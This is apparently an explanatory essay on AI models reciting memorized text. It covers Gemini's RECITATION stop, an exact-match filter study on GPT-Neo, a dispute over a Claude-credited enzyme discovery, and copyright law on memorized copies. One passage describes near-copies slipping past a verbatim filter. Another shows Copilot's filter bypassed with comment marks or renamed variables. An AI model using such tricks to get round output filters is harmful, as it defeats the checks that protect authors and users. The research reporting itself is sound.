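Google's Gemini API, which developers use to access its models, can stop an answer partway and give "RECITATION" as the reason. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says the output "may resemble certain data" and advises developers to make the prompt more unusual and raise the temperature. The guide doesn't identify the data, so developers can't tell from it what source to credit. A higher temperature may lead the model to write something different, but it may also change just enough words to avoid an exact match.

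The stop can also interrupt legitimate copying. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a legal assistant complains that the stop repeatedly cut off answers about contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded themselves. Text that a model copies from the prompt isn't recitation. If the complaint is accurate, the stop may respond to overlap regardless of where the model got the words, although leases also contain standard clauses that the model could have memorized.

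Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, showed how much a filter for exact matches can miss. They built one that acts during writing:

1. Store every ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in the training data. They used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't stored.
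2. Before the model adds a token, check whether it would complete a stored sequence.
3. If it would, set that token's probability to zero and choose from the others.

They tested the filter on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, giving each model 50 tokens of a training passage and letting it write the next 50. The filter made the outputs much less similar to the originals, but their average similarity stayed around 0.6 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which identical texts score 1. Some outputs were copies with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

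Ippolito and colleagues describe this as the model "cheating" the filter, but the model doesn't need to intend anything. When the filter removes the most probable token, the next most probable is often a slight variant, and the model can then continue the memorized text. Someone who saw only the output might take the variants for an attempt to hide copying.

They also tested Copilot with its filter on. Given the opening of a well-known function from the game Quake, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they put a comment mark in front of each line, or gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the rest. GitHub may have improved the filter since 2022, but the same problem affects any check that looks only for exact matches. Such a check can correctly report no match for a poem that isn't original.

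### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Borrowed ideas are even harder to detect, because they needn't share any wording with the source. A dispute that began in September 2026 shows what other evidence people use. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a system reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The company said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours to find the enzymes, whose function was still unknown.

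Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre had worked on the system for four years, often with Claude's help, and suspected that the discovery had drawn on that work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish summary of reporting by The New York Times.

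Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to the New York Times story, which the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt reported for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

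The two sides disagreed about who had shared what, how much direction the agents received, and what went into training. Training records and the agents' full instructions would be relevant to all three questions. Claude's own account would settle little without them, because a model could absorb an idea without retaining any passage that a search could match.

Similar findings are also weaker evidence of borrowing than similar sentences are. Two people are very unlikely to write the same fifty words independently, but anyone searching the same DNA database could find the same real pattern. Someone could repeat the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team first used Claude. If that model found the enzymes, the team's conversations weren't necessary for the discovery. If it didn't, that might just be because older models are less capable.

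The chatbot could have borrowed in this way for the lighthouse poem too. If it had reworded another poet's central image, the poem would still count as composition and pass every filter described above. The chatbot could truthfully say that it hadn't copied the lines, even though the idea was another poet's.

### Memorized copies and the law

A different question in copyright law is whether a model that has memorized a poem contains a copy of it even when nobody asks for the poem. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy only if someone can get the work out of it with relatively little effort.

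Whether a model contains a copy of a book would then vary from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening, so Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of it. The same procedure failed with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, even though the book was in the training data, and they think the model doesn't contain a copy of that novel in any meaningful legal sense.

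Books that come out only once in a thousand attempts are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper argue that it is odd to say that a model contains the one output that matches if it doesn't contain the other 999. They compare what the model stores to ingredients rather than a finished product. They acknowledge that the matching text may be far more probable than any one of the others, which is a difficulty for this argument.

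European courts have reached conflicting results on whether AI models contain copies of copyrighted works. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs at issue. US courts have not yet decided the question.

A finding that a model contains a copy would have large consequences. The developer could be liable even if the model never produced the text, and each download of an open-weight model would make another copy. The developer might still defend the copy as fair use, or as too trivial to count because its filters make the text so hard to obtain. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule that looks only at whether a model's output infringes. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases but had no clients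 as of July 2026.)

US courts usually test outputs for substantial similarity, so a near-copy that gets past an exact-match filter can still infringe copyright. This test applies whether or not the model could tell that it was reciting. Legality is also a poor guide to honesty. The Gettysburg Address is out of copyright, so a chatbot that presented it as a new speech would mislead the user without infringing anything. A chatbot that recited the lighthouse poem and correctly named the poet would be honest, but the poet might still have a claim.
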